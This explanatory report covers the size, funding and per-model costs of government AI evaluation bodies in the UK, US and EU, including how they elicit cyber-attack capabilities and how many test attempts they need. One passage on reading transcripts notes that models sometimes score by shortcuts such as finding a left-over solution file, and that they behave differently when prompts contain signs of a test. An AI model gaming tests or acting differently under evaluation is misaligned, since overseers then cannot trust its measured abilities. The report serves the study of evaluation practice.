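# How large a government AI evaluation body must be, and what it costs to have many of them

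## What does a government AI evaluation body do, and what would its "minimum efficient scale" be?

A government AI evaluation body tests the most capable AI models, or commissions others to test them, and tells officials and sometimes the public what those models can do. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments now have one. These bodies look mainly for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. How large such a body has to be depends on what the testing involves.

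The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) takes the term from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a summit in England in November 2023. The declaration used it for highly capable models that could perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Because the definition is relative, a model at the frontier in 2024 is ordinary by 2026, and the tests become outdated too.

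### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, could carry out cyber-attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the set-up and its limits, which makes the case convenient to follow.

Testers first need access to the model. Anyone can test a released model as an ordinary customer, but access before release, called pre-deployment access, requires the company's consent. Some testers can only send prompts and read answers, while others see the model's internals and the company's own documents. Commercial models also refuse many dangerous requests, so to find out what a model is capable of, testers need a version that does not refuse. CAISI, the US testing centre, announced in May 2026 that developers frequently supply it with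 models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

The next step is test design. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which the evaluation bodies of ten jurisdictions belong, set out an order of work in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators should state why they are testing, define the capability they mean to measure, and only then choose tasks, checking that the tasks measure that capability. It is easy to choose tasks that measure something else. For example, a multiple-choice exam on network security measures knowledge, and a model could pass it without being able to break into anything.

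UK AISI used two kinds of task. Its capture-the-flag challenges each test one skill in isolation, requiring a model to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to recover a hidden "flag". The institute also built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where an attacker must complete a chain of 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. Evaluators can save money by using public tests, but companies may have trained their models on them, so the Network advises keeping questions or answers private.

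Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts. Testers who put in too little effort miss abilities the model has, and those who tune their prompts on the tasks that produce the final score overstate its abilities. The Network therefore recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets: two to five for exploring by hand, 70–80% as a rule of thumb for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30%, which nobody looks at beforehand, for the final run. For Mythos Preview, UK AISI explicitly directed the model to attack, gave it network access and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on each attempt at the simulated network. Performance was still climbing at that limit, and the institute expects that more tokens would have raised it further, so the result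 is closer to a lower bound than to a measurement of the model's best.

Models can respond differently to the same prompt on different occasions, so testers repeat their runs. UK AISI ran Mythos Preview ten times. The model took over the whole network in three of those attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If Mythos Preview's true success rate were 30%, a body that could afford only one attempt would have a 70% chance of missing the takeover, and a body that could afford three would still miss it about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Even ten attempts give an imprecise estimate. By the standard exact method, three successes in ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

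Evaluators also need something to compare a model's score with. The Network gives the example of a model that scores 10% on a test, which nobody can call strong or poor without knowing how people do. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. This estimate is useful, but it is not a strict human baseline, which requires skilled people to attempt the task and have their results recorded. If ten professionals each spent 20 hours, one task would take 200 hours of specialist time, so a body might understandably settle for an estimate.

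Before writing a report, evaluators read transcripts of the test runs to catch problems that aggregate scores hide. Models sometimes score well by a shortcut, such as finding a solution file left in the test environment, and sometimes behave differently when the prompt contains signs of a test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises some principles for reports that the Network's members agreed on. Reports should give enough detail for others to repeat the work, state the uncertainty, and make the main findings readable to non-specialists. The Mythos Preview report mostly follows these principles. In it, UK AISI concluded that the model can, without human help, attack small and weakly defended company networks once it has a way in. UK AISI added that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that it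 could not say how the model would fare against a well-defended target.

### The bodies and their names

UK AISI began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* connects the last change with a sharper focus on national security. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It studies cyber misuse, how well companies' safeguards hold, whether models behave as their makers intend, and how far models can influence people's views. It has no power to block a release. Araujo and colleagues found that the original US and Japanese institutes also lacked this power, and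 they treat the lack of regulatory powers as one of the defining features of this type of institute.

The US body, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had three names. The Biden administration announced it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a change that seems to follow from President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk pledges SpaceXSI rebrand after Trump's executive order*, 2026). Reuters was using the new name by 12 October (*US AI testing agency officials to move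 to White House*, 2026). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assesses models from rival countries. It has lately stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

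The EU AI Office, a unit of the European Commission dating from early 2024, both tests AI models and enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Araujo and colleagues group it with the institutes because it has a unit for AI safety, treats the evaluation of general-purpose models as a core activity and represents the EU at the institutes' meetings. The EU's code of practice for these models requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, so part of the Office's work is presumably to judge tests that companies have run themselves.

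The Network, which wrote the July 2026 guidance, began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its *Mission Statement*, the founding members committed to aligning their research, testing and guidance. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After talks in San Diego in 2025, they dropped "safety institutes" from the name and made the UK coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The guidance was the Network's first on best practice, and its completion coincided with a meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

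### Fixed cost, per-model cost and average cost

Some of the cost of the Mythos Preview evaluation would have been the same whether UK AISI tested one model that year or thirty. These fixed costs include building the simulated network and the capture-the-flag suite, employing cyber specialists, setting up secure computers, and collecting human baselines from skilled people, which can be reused for every later model that attempts the same task. Each additional model adds per-model costs for arranging access, elicitation, the tokens for every repeated attempt, reading transcripts and writing the report.

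Fixed costs do not stay paid. No model could complete an expert-level capture-the-flag task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. UK AISI already expects that simulated networks without defences will soon be too easy to separate the strongest models, and plans harder ones. So it makes sense to count by the year. Let F be the annual cost of keeping a body and its tests up to date, c the cost of testing one more model, and M the number of models it tests in the year. The average cost of an evaluation is then

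AC(M) = F/M + c

The first term shrinks as the fixed cost is spread over more models, so the average falls toward c but never reaches it. As a purely illustrative example, suppose a body's fixed cost is 20 times its per-model cost.

| Models tested per year (M) | Average cost per evaluation | Saving per evaluation if M doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21c | 48% |
| 5 | 5c | 40% |
| 20 | 2c | 25% |
| 80 | 1.25c | 10% |
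| 160 | 1.13c | 6% |

The minimum efficient scale is the smallest size at which average cost stops falling appreciably. Average cost in this formula never stops falling completely, so someone has to decide what counts as appreciable. One workable rule is that a body has reached efficient scale when doubling its output would cut average cost by no more than 10%. Going from M models to 2M saves F/(2M) on each evaluation, which is F/(2(F + cM)) as a share of average cost. Setting this share equal to 10% gives M = 4F/c, or 80 models a year in the table. Total spending is then F + cM = 5F, so a body at this scale spends five times its fixed cost, whatever the cost of testing one more model. A 5% cut-off raises the figure to ten times.

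The formula holds c constant, but in practice c could fall as staff learn or rise as a few specialists spread themselves over too many models. If companies release fewer than 4F/c frontier models in a year, even a single body that tested all of them for the whole world would not reach efficient scale.

### The credibility threshold

Efficient scale measures only cost, on the assumption that each evaluation is good enough to use. The credibility threshold, by contrast, is the smallest size at which a body's findings are reliable enough to justify changing a decision. A body that can afford only one attempt per model is cheap to run, but in the Mythos Preview case it would more likely than not have reported that the model could not take over the network, which is worse than no report if a minister relies on it.

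Below the threshold, a body produces nothing usable, so even a low budget is poor value. Between the threshold and the efficient scale, its work is usable but expensive per model, because it spreads its fixed cost over few models. In the table, a body that properly tests five models a year pays four times as much per model as one that tests 80. Whether that higher cost justifies closing the smaller body depends on what a government gains from having its own.

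The gap between the two sizes can also disappear. If testing one more model costs more than four times the annual fixed cost, then 4F/c is less than one, and a body that tests a single model well is already efficient. Splitting the world's models among several small bodies would then cost at most a quarter more per evaluation than the floor. Much of the argument about how many bodies to have therefore depends on the ratio of F to c.

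### Three ways to estimate the efficient scale

Economists have three standard methods for finding the efficient scale of a plant or firm. In an engineering estimate, they list everything a plant of a given size would need, add up the prices, and repeat this for other sizes until average cost levels off. In a statistical comparison, they collect the costs and outputs of many existing plants and fit a curve, adjusting for differences in wages and other prices.

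Stigler's *The Economies of Scale* (1958) offered an alternative that needs no cost data, called the survivor method. The analyst sorts the firms in an industry by size and tracks each size class's share of total output over time. If competition works, the efficient classes are those that keep or gain share. The method is appealing because survival reflects every cost a firm faces, including those missing from its accounts. Giordano's *Using the Survivor Technique to Estimate Returns to Scale* (2003) describes a slow but steady literature since Stigler's article. The economic historian Atack notes that most applications concerned anti-trust questions in twentieth-century industries, and that even when the method's assumptions hold, it gives only descriptive estimates of the best size.

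Those assumptions fail for evaluation bodies. Governments rather than markets decide which of them survive, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the cost of an evaluation. In April 2026, for example, the US centre's director lost the job within days of getting it, according to ABC News, and the centre carried on without a permanent head after his successor resigned. Nobody can calculate each body's share of output either, because evaluations aren't sold and so have no price by which to weigh a quick multiple-choice run against ten attempts at a 32-step attack.

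The statistical comparison has the same problem. In addition, about a dozen bodies are too few to fit a cost curve with any confidence, especially when their mandates differ as much as those of the EU AI Office and UK AISI, which also funds outside research.

That leaves the engineering estimate. Its inputs, such as tokens, salaries and specialist hours, all have prices, but the result is sensitive to a judgement about what good testing requires, which the method can't supply. If most of F goes on building tests, using a suite that stays useful for two years instead of one cuts the annual cost by nearly half. The efficient budget is a multiple of F, so it also falls by nearly half.

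## How large are the existing bodies, and what have they produced?

The budgets and staff numbers of the existing bodies show what governments have so far been prepared to pay for, whereas an engineering estimate starts from what good testing requires. The table compares UK AISI, the US centre CAISI and the EU AI Office. British sums appear in dollars at the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which put £120 million at $161 million in late October 2026.

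| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money per year | £66m (about $89m), before an extra £120m announced in October 2026 | $10m, plus $5m a year from a two-year loan | Initial budget with no stated period (2024) |
| Staff | Over 100 technical, plus policy, operations and strategy teams | Less than a third of UK AISI's | Over 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit |
| Testing | Over 30 models | Continues, but no published reports since June 2026 | Power to demand access to models since August 2026 |

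### British money, computers and staff

AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year, backed by long-term commitments. The 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, points to a slightly lower figure. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute would receive £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan, and Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covered 2026–27 to 2029–30. If the institute's share covers the same four years, it averages £60 million a year. The other £6 million could come from another budget line, or the yearly amounts could vary around the average. Either way, the institute's regular funding is between £60 million and £66 million a year.

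The October 2026 Budget added a further £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists the same sum among the Budget measures. The Treasury did not state how many years the money has to last, although it said that £23 million for the AI Economics Institute, which studies the effects of AI on jobs and growth, would cover the next three years. The length of the period matters a good deal, as the table shows for three possibilities.

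| If the £120m covers | Extra per year | Total per year, added to £66m | Multiple of CAISSI's $10m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | £60m | £126m | 17 |
| 3 years | £40m | £106m | 14 |
| 4 years | £30m | £96m | 13 |

Three years is only a guess, though a reasonable one by analogy with the AI Economics Institute. Even if the period is four years, the institute's annual funding would rise by about 45%.

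The same Budget also funded work that is easy to confuse with model testing. Professional Security reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The Treasury also announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, which is different from testing whether a model could help someone create one. Adding these sums to the institute's budget would overstate what the UK spends on evaluation, though the new unit may well take on incident work that would otherwise have fallen to the institute.

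Some of the institute's resources do not appear in its budget. AISI has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing power in the AI Research Resource, the UK's pool of public supercomputers for AI research, and in a programme to build an even faster machine. The pool includes Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which opened in July 2025. The £1.5 billion is the value of the machines, which AISI shares with other researchers, and priority access gives it a better place in the queue. As a rough illustration, if the machines lasted five years, they would cost £300 million a year, and if AISI used a tenth of them, its share would be worth £30 million a year, equal to almost half its cash budget.

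Testers of a closed model need the company's permission and a supply of tokens more than they need a supercomputer, because the company normally runs the model on its own servers. This public computing power helps more with models whose developers have released the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), because testers can run and fine-tune those models themselves. It also helps with research into safeguards and into why models behave as they do.

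In the DSIT (2026) annual report, Emran Mian, the department's senior official, writes that the institute has grown to over 100 technical staff. It also employs people in policy, operations and strategy. Many of the technical staff came from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute has more people for this work than the other two bodies, but it must compete with AI companies to employ them.

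### The American budget and the size of the British lead

CAISI received $10 million in regular funding in each fiscal year from 2024 through 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Inflation has reduced what that amount can buy. UK AISI receives nearly three times as much in a single year as CAISI received in all three.

The centre is to receive a $10 million loan over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that pays for agencies' technology projects. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts half of the loan, which brings the centre's funding for the year to about $15 million, and concludes that the British institute has almost six times as much. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) leaves out the loan and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the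 British one.

Most of the difference between the two comparisons comes from the loan, and a smaller part from the choice of British figure. The table gives the British budget as a multiple of the American one on each basis.

| British budget | American budget without the loan ($10m) | American budget with half the loan ($15m) |
|---|---|---|
| £60m a year ($81m), the Spending Review average | 8.1 | 5.4 |
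| £66m a year ($89m), the institute's own figure | 8.9 | 5.9 |

Transformer's "almost six" matches the institute's own figure if the loan is included. The Associated Press gives no British figure, but its "one-eighth" fits the Spending Review average, and £66 million would give the same ratio if the pound were weaker. The American budget without the loan is closer to one-ninth of the British one, using the institute's own figure and October's exchange rate.

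The $15 million figure, which includes the loan, better reflects what CAISSI can do this year, because the centre can spend borrowed money on staff and tests. The loan runs out after two years, so $10 million is a better guide to the centre's long-run size. If the centre had to repay the whole loan from a flat budget, the loan would only have brought spending forward. The Budget's £120 million will widen the gap whether or not the loan is counted, whatever period it turns out to cover.

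Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that government struggles to recruit people who can test AI models because they can easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to be able to bring in talented people for limited "tours of duty". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

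Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, CAISSI, but does not give CAISSI's headcount or specify whether the comparison covers technical staff or everyone. If it covers technical staff, and the British number is close to 100, CAISSI has at most about 33. If it covers everyone, and the British institute had, say, 200 employees, the limit would be about 66. CAISSI is small on either reading. Transformer nevertheless describes it as widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. A few people of that quality may find things that a larger team would miss, although they cannot test many models at once.

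### Forty people or thirty-six in Brussels

The European figures appear to conflict. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández reported that a member of the European Parliament had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, replied in writing that the AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A few days before the office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff.

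Neither article explains the difference. Stan may have left out some people whom Virkkunen counted in the safety unit, such as support staff. Some people may also have left between the two counts, or the counts may cover different teams. The Commission's figure is the better one for the size of the safety unit because it comes from a formal answer to Parliament that names the unit. With either figure, UK AISI has far more technical staff. It would have about two and a half times as many even if all of the Commission's 40 or so were technical, and Virkkunen said only that a majority were.

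The EU has a little testing capacity outside this unit. Virkkunen added that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. But the office's staff also have duties that British and American testers do not. Since August the office has been able to demand documents from companies, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Any fine will need evidence and legal argument that a company can't easily overturn, so some of the 140 will work on cases rather than tests. Counting the whole office as evaluators would make it look larger than UK AISI, but counting only the safety unit would leave out the people who give the tests legal effect.

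### Canada, Singapore and the other national bodies in 2024

*The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers*, published in September 2024 by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, compared the money that governments had announced for their institutes. The United States came last, behind the United Kingdom, the EU, Canada and Singapore. That ranking can mislead because the totals covered different numbers of years. When the group converted them into annual amounts, the American position improved to "middling at best".

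Annual budgets are more useful than totals for comparing evaluation bodies, because staff and tests have to be paid for every year. A promise of $50 million over five years and a promise of $10 million for one year both provide $10 million a year. For the EU, the group assumed a five-year period because the sources for its "initial budget" did not specify one. A shorter period would mean a higher annual figure.

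France and Japan had not yet announced budgets for their institutes then, and South Korea and Australia were still planning theirs. The comparison therefore shows how the bodies began but is a poor guide to their current size. It does show that the American budget was modest by international standards from the start. The group thought this odd because private investment in AI was far higher in the US than in any other country with an institute. It also complained that the US institute was housed in a leaky building.

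### Spending per technical employee

The institute's £66 million budget comes to £660,000 (about $890,000) for each of 100 technical staff. It has more than 100, so the true figure is lower. With 150, it would be £440,000. The budget also pays for managers, policy staff, model access, contractors, secure computers and outside research, so these figures are not salaries.

AISI has more than £15 million to give to outside researchers, but does not specify over how many years, or whether the money comes out of its £66 million budget. If it paid out £15 million from that budget in one year, £51 million would remain for its own work. That is about a quarter less than the full budget, and comes to £510,000 for each of 100 technical staff. The budget figure could also understate the institute's resources, because it leaves out most of the value of the public supercomputers.

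With the loan included, UK AISI has about 5.9 times CAISI's budget and more than three times its staff. It therefore spends at most about twice as much per employee (5.9 ÷ 3 ≈ 2), or at most about three times as much if the loan is excluded. If the staff ratio were four to one, UK AISI would spend about one and a half times as much per employee with the loan included. The larger British budget therefore pays partly for more staff and partly for more resources per person, such as tokens and specialist contractors.

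The extra £120 million will raise the British institute's spending per head unless it also hires. If the money covers three years and the technical staff stays at 100, the figure would rise from £660,000 to over £1 million. Keeping it at £660,000 would take about 160 technical staff. Given Kratsios's point about private-sector pay, the institute may find it easier to spend more on computing and outside research than to recruit 60 more specialists quickly.

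### Models tested, reports and credited findings

The clearest figure for output is also British. According to the DSIT annual report, published in July 2026, the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. That is about a dozen a year if the count runs from the institute's launch in November 2023 to the end of the financial year in March 2026. The figure comes from the department that runs the institute, without a breakdown, so a brief check after release and a long study like the one of Claude Mythos Preview may each count as one model.

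Even so, a dozen a year is low compared with the earlier illustration, where efficient scale was 80. In that illustration, a body that tested 12 models a year would pay an average of about 2.7 times the cost of testing one more model, more than double the average at 80. If British costs were similar, even a body with £66 million a year would be well short of efficient scale. Whether they are depends on how much it costs to test one more model thoroughly.

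The institute has tested a dozen models a year, or about one for every eight of its present technical staff, though the team was smaller in earlier years. Either each test takes a great deal of labour or much of the staff's time goes to other work. The second is probably at least part of the explanation, because the institute also does a good deal of research. A smaller body that only tested models might therefore match more of the institute's testing than the difference in budgets implies.

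The institute also publishes Inspect, a free software platform that other testers can use to build and run evaluations. The department describes Inspect as an international reference point. The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together its findings on how the abilities of leading models are changing. The department also says the institute has access agreements with all the major developers. These outputs are part of what the money has bought, though a count of models tested leaves them out. A platform that many laboratories use may be worth more than several additional test reports.

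CAISI has much less public output to count. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, though two people familiar with its work told Transformer that it has continued to test models. A month earlier the Commerce Department had removed, without explanation, a section of its website on the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre could have tested as many models as UK AISI in the second half of 2026 without the public knowing, so the lack of published reports after June is not evidence that $10 million or $15 million is too little to produce them.

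Some findings do become public through system cards, the documents in which a company describes a new model and the tests on it. Transformer compared OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable. Each listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from the American centre. This is the most direct comparison of the two bodies' results, because American companies made the models and the American government had reason to examine them.

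The evidence is still thin, because it consists of two cards from two companies, and the companies decide what goes into them. CAISI may have reported problems privately, or sent its results only to other parts of the US government. It also has an agreement with UK AISI to share research and testing, so its work could have reached a company as part of a British finding. The cards show that UK AISI's staff found vulnerabilities that the developers considered worth acknowledging, but they don't show how many CAISI's staff found, or whether more money would have raised that number.

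The American and British bodies also differ in influence, and budgets seem to explain little of the difference. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. The American centre appears to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities, yet Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little effect on the decision. Senior White House staff and cabinet members made the decision among themselves. The British institute cannot block a release either, but it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and feeds its findings into regulation. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

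These connections make officials more likely to act on a finding, and they cost very little. A body may therefore deserve attention and not get it. Transformer doubts that raising the American centre's funding to the British level would by itself give it the authority to do its job, because neither the government nor the companies are legally required to listen to it.

The EU AI Office, by contrast, has a small technical unit and strong legal powers. Virkkunen told Parliament that from August 2026 companies would have to comply with the office's requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models. By early December the office had held those powers for only four months, so it was too early to judge what 40 people can do from its number of evaluations or fines.

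## What does it cost to test one frontier model well?

UK AISI's £66 million a year works out to about £5.5 million for each of the dozen or so models it tests annually. Testing a model must cost much less than that, because the money also pays for research, grants and software. A better estimate starts from what a tester has to buy, which the table sorts into fixed and per-model costs.

| Cost | Type | What makes it larger |
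|---|---|---|
| Building tasks and simulated networks | Fixed, until models find them too easy | Specialists' hours |
| Human baselines | Fixed for each task | Length of the task, number of people |
| Secure computers and test environment | Fixed | Strength of the attackers it must withstand |
| Arranging access with the company | Per-model | Conditions each company sets |
| Elicitation | Mostly per-model | Staff time |
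| Tokens | Per-model | Tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt |
| Reading transcripts and writing the report | Per-model | Length and number of attempts |
| Studies with human participants | Per-model | Number of people, time in the laboratory |

### Tasks and human baselines

In its first year the British institute, AISI, built test suites for cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. It says this took thousands of hours. Five thousand hours, for example, is about three people working full-time for a year.

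The cost of a human baseline depends mostly on how long the task takes. For its chemistry and biology questions, AISI tested PhD holders and professionals with equivalent experience. They scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. A specialist can answer many such questions in a day, so this kind of baseline is affordable. Models have since far surpassed the biology experts, and AISI could show this for each new model without testing people again.

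Tasks that last a day or more cost much more. METR, a non-profit organisation, reports a time horizon as its main result for each AI model. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model can complete on its own at a given success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) describes METR's suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. Only 5 of those 31 have measured human times, and METR relies on estimates for the other 26. The longest tasks largely determine the results for the strongest models, so if the estimates for those tasks were double the true times, a model's horizon could look up to twice as long as it is.

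Measuring the 26 missing times would be expensive but affordable. If three people attempted each task and each took 20 hours, the work would take 1,560 hours and cost $156,000 at $100 an hour. Some people would fail or give up, so METR would have to pay for more attempts than it could use. Finding these people may be harder than paying them, because AI companies also want to hire anyone who can finish the tasks.

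### Tokens and the July 2026 warning

Testers limit the tokens, steps or time a model may use on each attempt, which keeps tests affordable and makes scores comparable. Until recently these limits rarely changed the result, because models strayed from the task, so extra tokens did not help. In March 2026 AISI published evidence, gathered with the AI security company Irregular, that tests with standard limits may now understate what models can do on cyber tasks.

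The institute extended this work to other subjects in July. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarised the resulting briefing as a warning that low-budget evaluations could distort decisions on risk and on whether to release a model. The technical details are in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026). They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They allowed between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt, up to a thousand times the usual limit, and ran every task five times with feedback on whether each answer was correct and five times without. They also reused the institute's existing results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a limit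 of 50 million tokens, and on the 32-step network The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that a low token limit can understate a model's cyber abilities. Models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. No model could complete The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million. The institute also estimated that the best models could complete cyber tasks roughly 2 hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks 14 hours long with 50 million. A body that saved money by using the smaller limit would therefore have underestimated this task length by a factor of about seven.

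All ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. The newer models gained more from extra tokens than the older ones, so a body that keeps the same limit from year to year will understate progress as well as current capabilities. Among models released over the past year, the trend in the length of task they could manage was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

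Extra tokens help more in some subjects than in others. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, going far past the usual limit raised scores by only 0.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 percentage points. Scores rose by about 12 points each on FrontierMath and on a set of expert questions called Humanity's Last Exam, though the mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The institute's briefing reports a larger gain on software tasks, about 25%, because it starts from 1 million tokens, while published software tests usually allow more than that already.

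A body can therefore save money on medical questions and should spend it on testing cyber-attacks. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing whether an attack succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used a simple set-up, with one standard set of tools for all models. Better tools could raise the scores, so the results are a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get from the same models. However, the cyber runs told models when they had succeeded, which a real attacker would not always know.

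The token limits also cap the bill for testing one model. The 71 cyber tasks, with five attempts each at up to 50 million tokens, use at most 17.75 billion tokens, and five attempts at The Last Ones use at most another 0.5 billion. The total is about $18,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, or about $183,000 at $10. Real bills would be lower because an attempt ends when the model succeeds.

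Costs measured elsewhere vary just as much. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents across benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 a run and about $4,400 per model. Yet running a frontier model once through GAIA, a single benchmark, can cost $2,829 before discounts for text the model has already processed. In another project, the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33 depending on how testers configured the agent. A small body could therefore waste more money through careless configuration than it saves by cutting attempts.

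### How many attempts are enough

Claude Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones, one of UK AISI's two simulated networks, in three of ten attempts, and a later version of the same model succeeded in six of ten. McFadyen and colleagues note that the later version was the first model to complete both networks. The model seems to have become twice as good at the task.

Ten attempts each are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88% for six successes in ten attempts and 7% to 65% for three in ten, so the two overlap widely. Even if both versions had the same true success rate, chance could produce a gap of three or more successes up to about 26% of the time.

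A standard formula gives the number of attempts needed to tell two success rates apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In this formula, n is the number of attempts for each version, and p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a difference that does. With rates of 30% and 60%, n is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.09, or about 39. So a body needs about 40 attempts for each version, four times as many as UK AISI made. With ten each, its chance of detecting the difference would be below one in three.

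Some decisions don't need that comparison. If a minister only wants to know whether a model can take over such a network at all, one success is enough to show that it can. The table shows how the number of attempts needed depends on the question, assuming that each attempt at The Last Ones uses all 100 million tokens.

| What the body wants to know | Attempts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model can ever succeed, if it does so 30% of the time | 9 | 0.9 billion |
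| Whether the model can ever succeed, if it does so 5% of the time | 59 | 5.9 billion |
| Whether one version is better than another (30% against 60%) | 40 for each | 8 billion for both |
| The success rate to within 2.5 points either way, if it is about 30% | About 1,600 | 160 billion |

The first two rows give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and the last uses a 97% interval. Ten attempts were reasonable for finding out whether Mythos Preview could do it, but they would probably have missed an ability that appeared in one try out of 20.

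A body can't make extra attempts cheap just by shortening each one. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens cost as much as one of 100 million, but none would reach the 30 million tokens that The Last Ones requires. Shorter attempts work better on questions that don't need a long chain of steps. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed number of tokens across ten attempts instead of using them all on one, the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions with at least one correct answer rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%.

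### When to stop sampling

UK AISI has built a tool called optstop to avoid paying for attempts that would add no useful information. A tester normally decides in advance to run every question, say, ten times. As results come in, optstop calculates a range that probably contains the model's true score. It stops repeating a question, or a whole group of questions, when the range is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a group that meets neither condition runs to the end of its planned budget.

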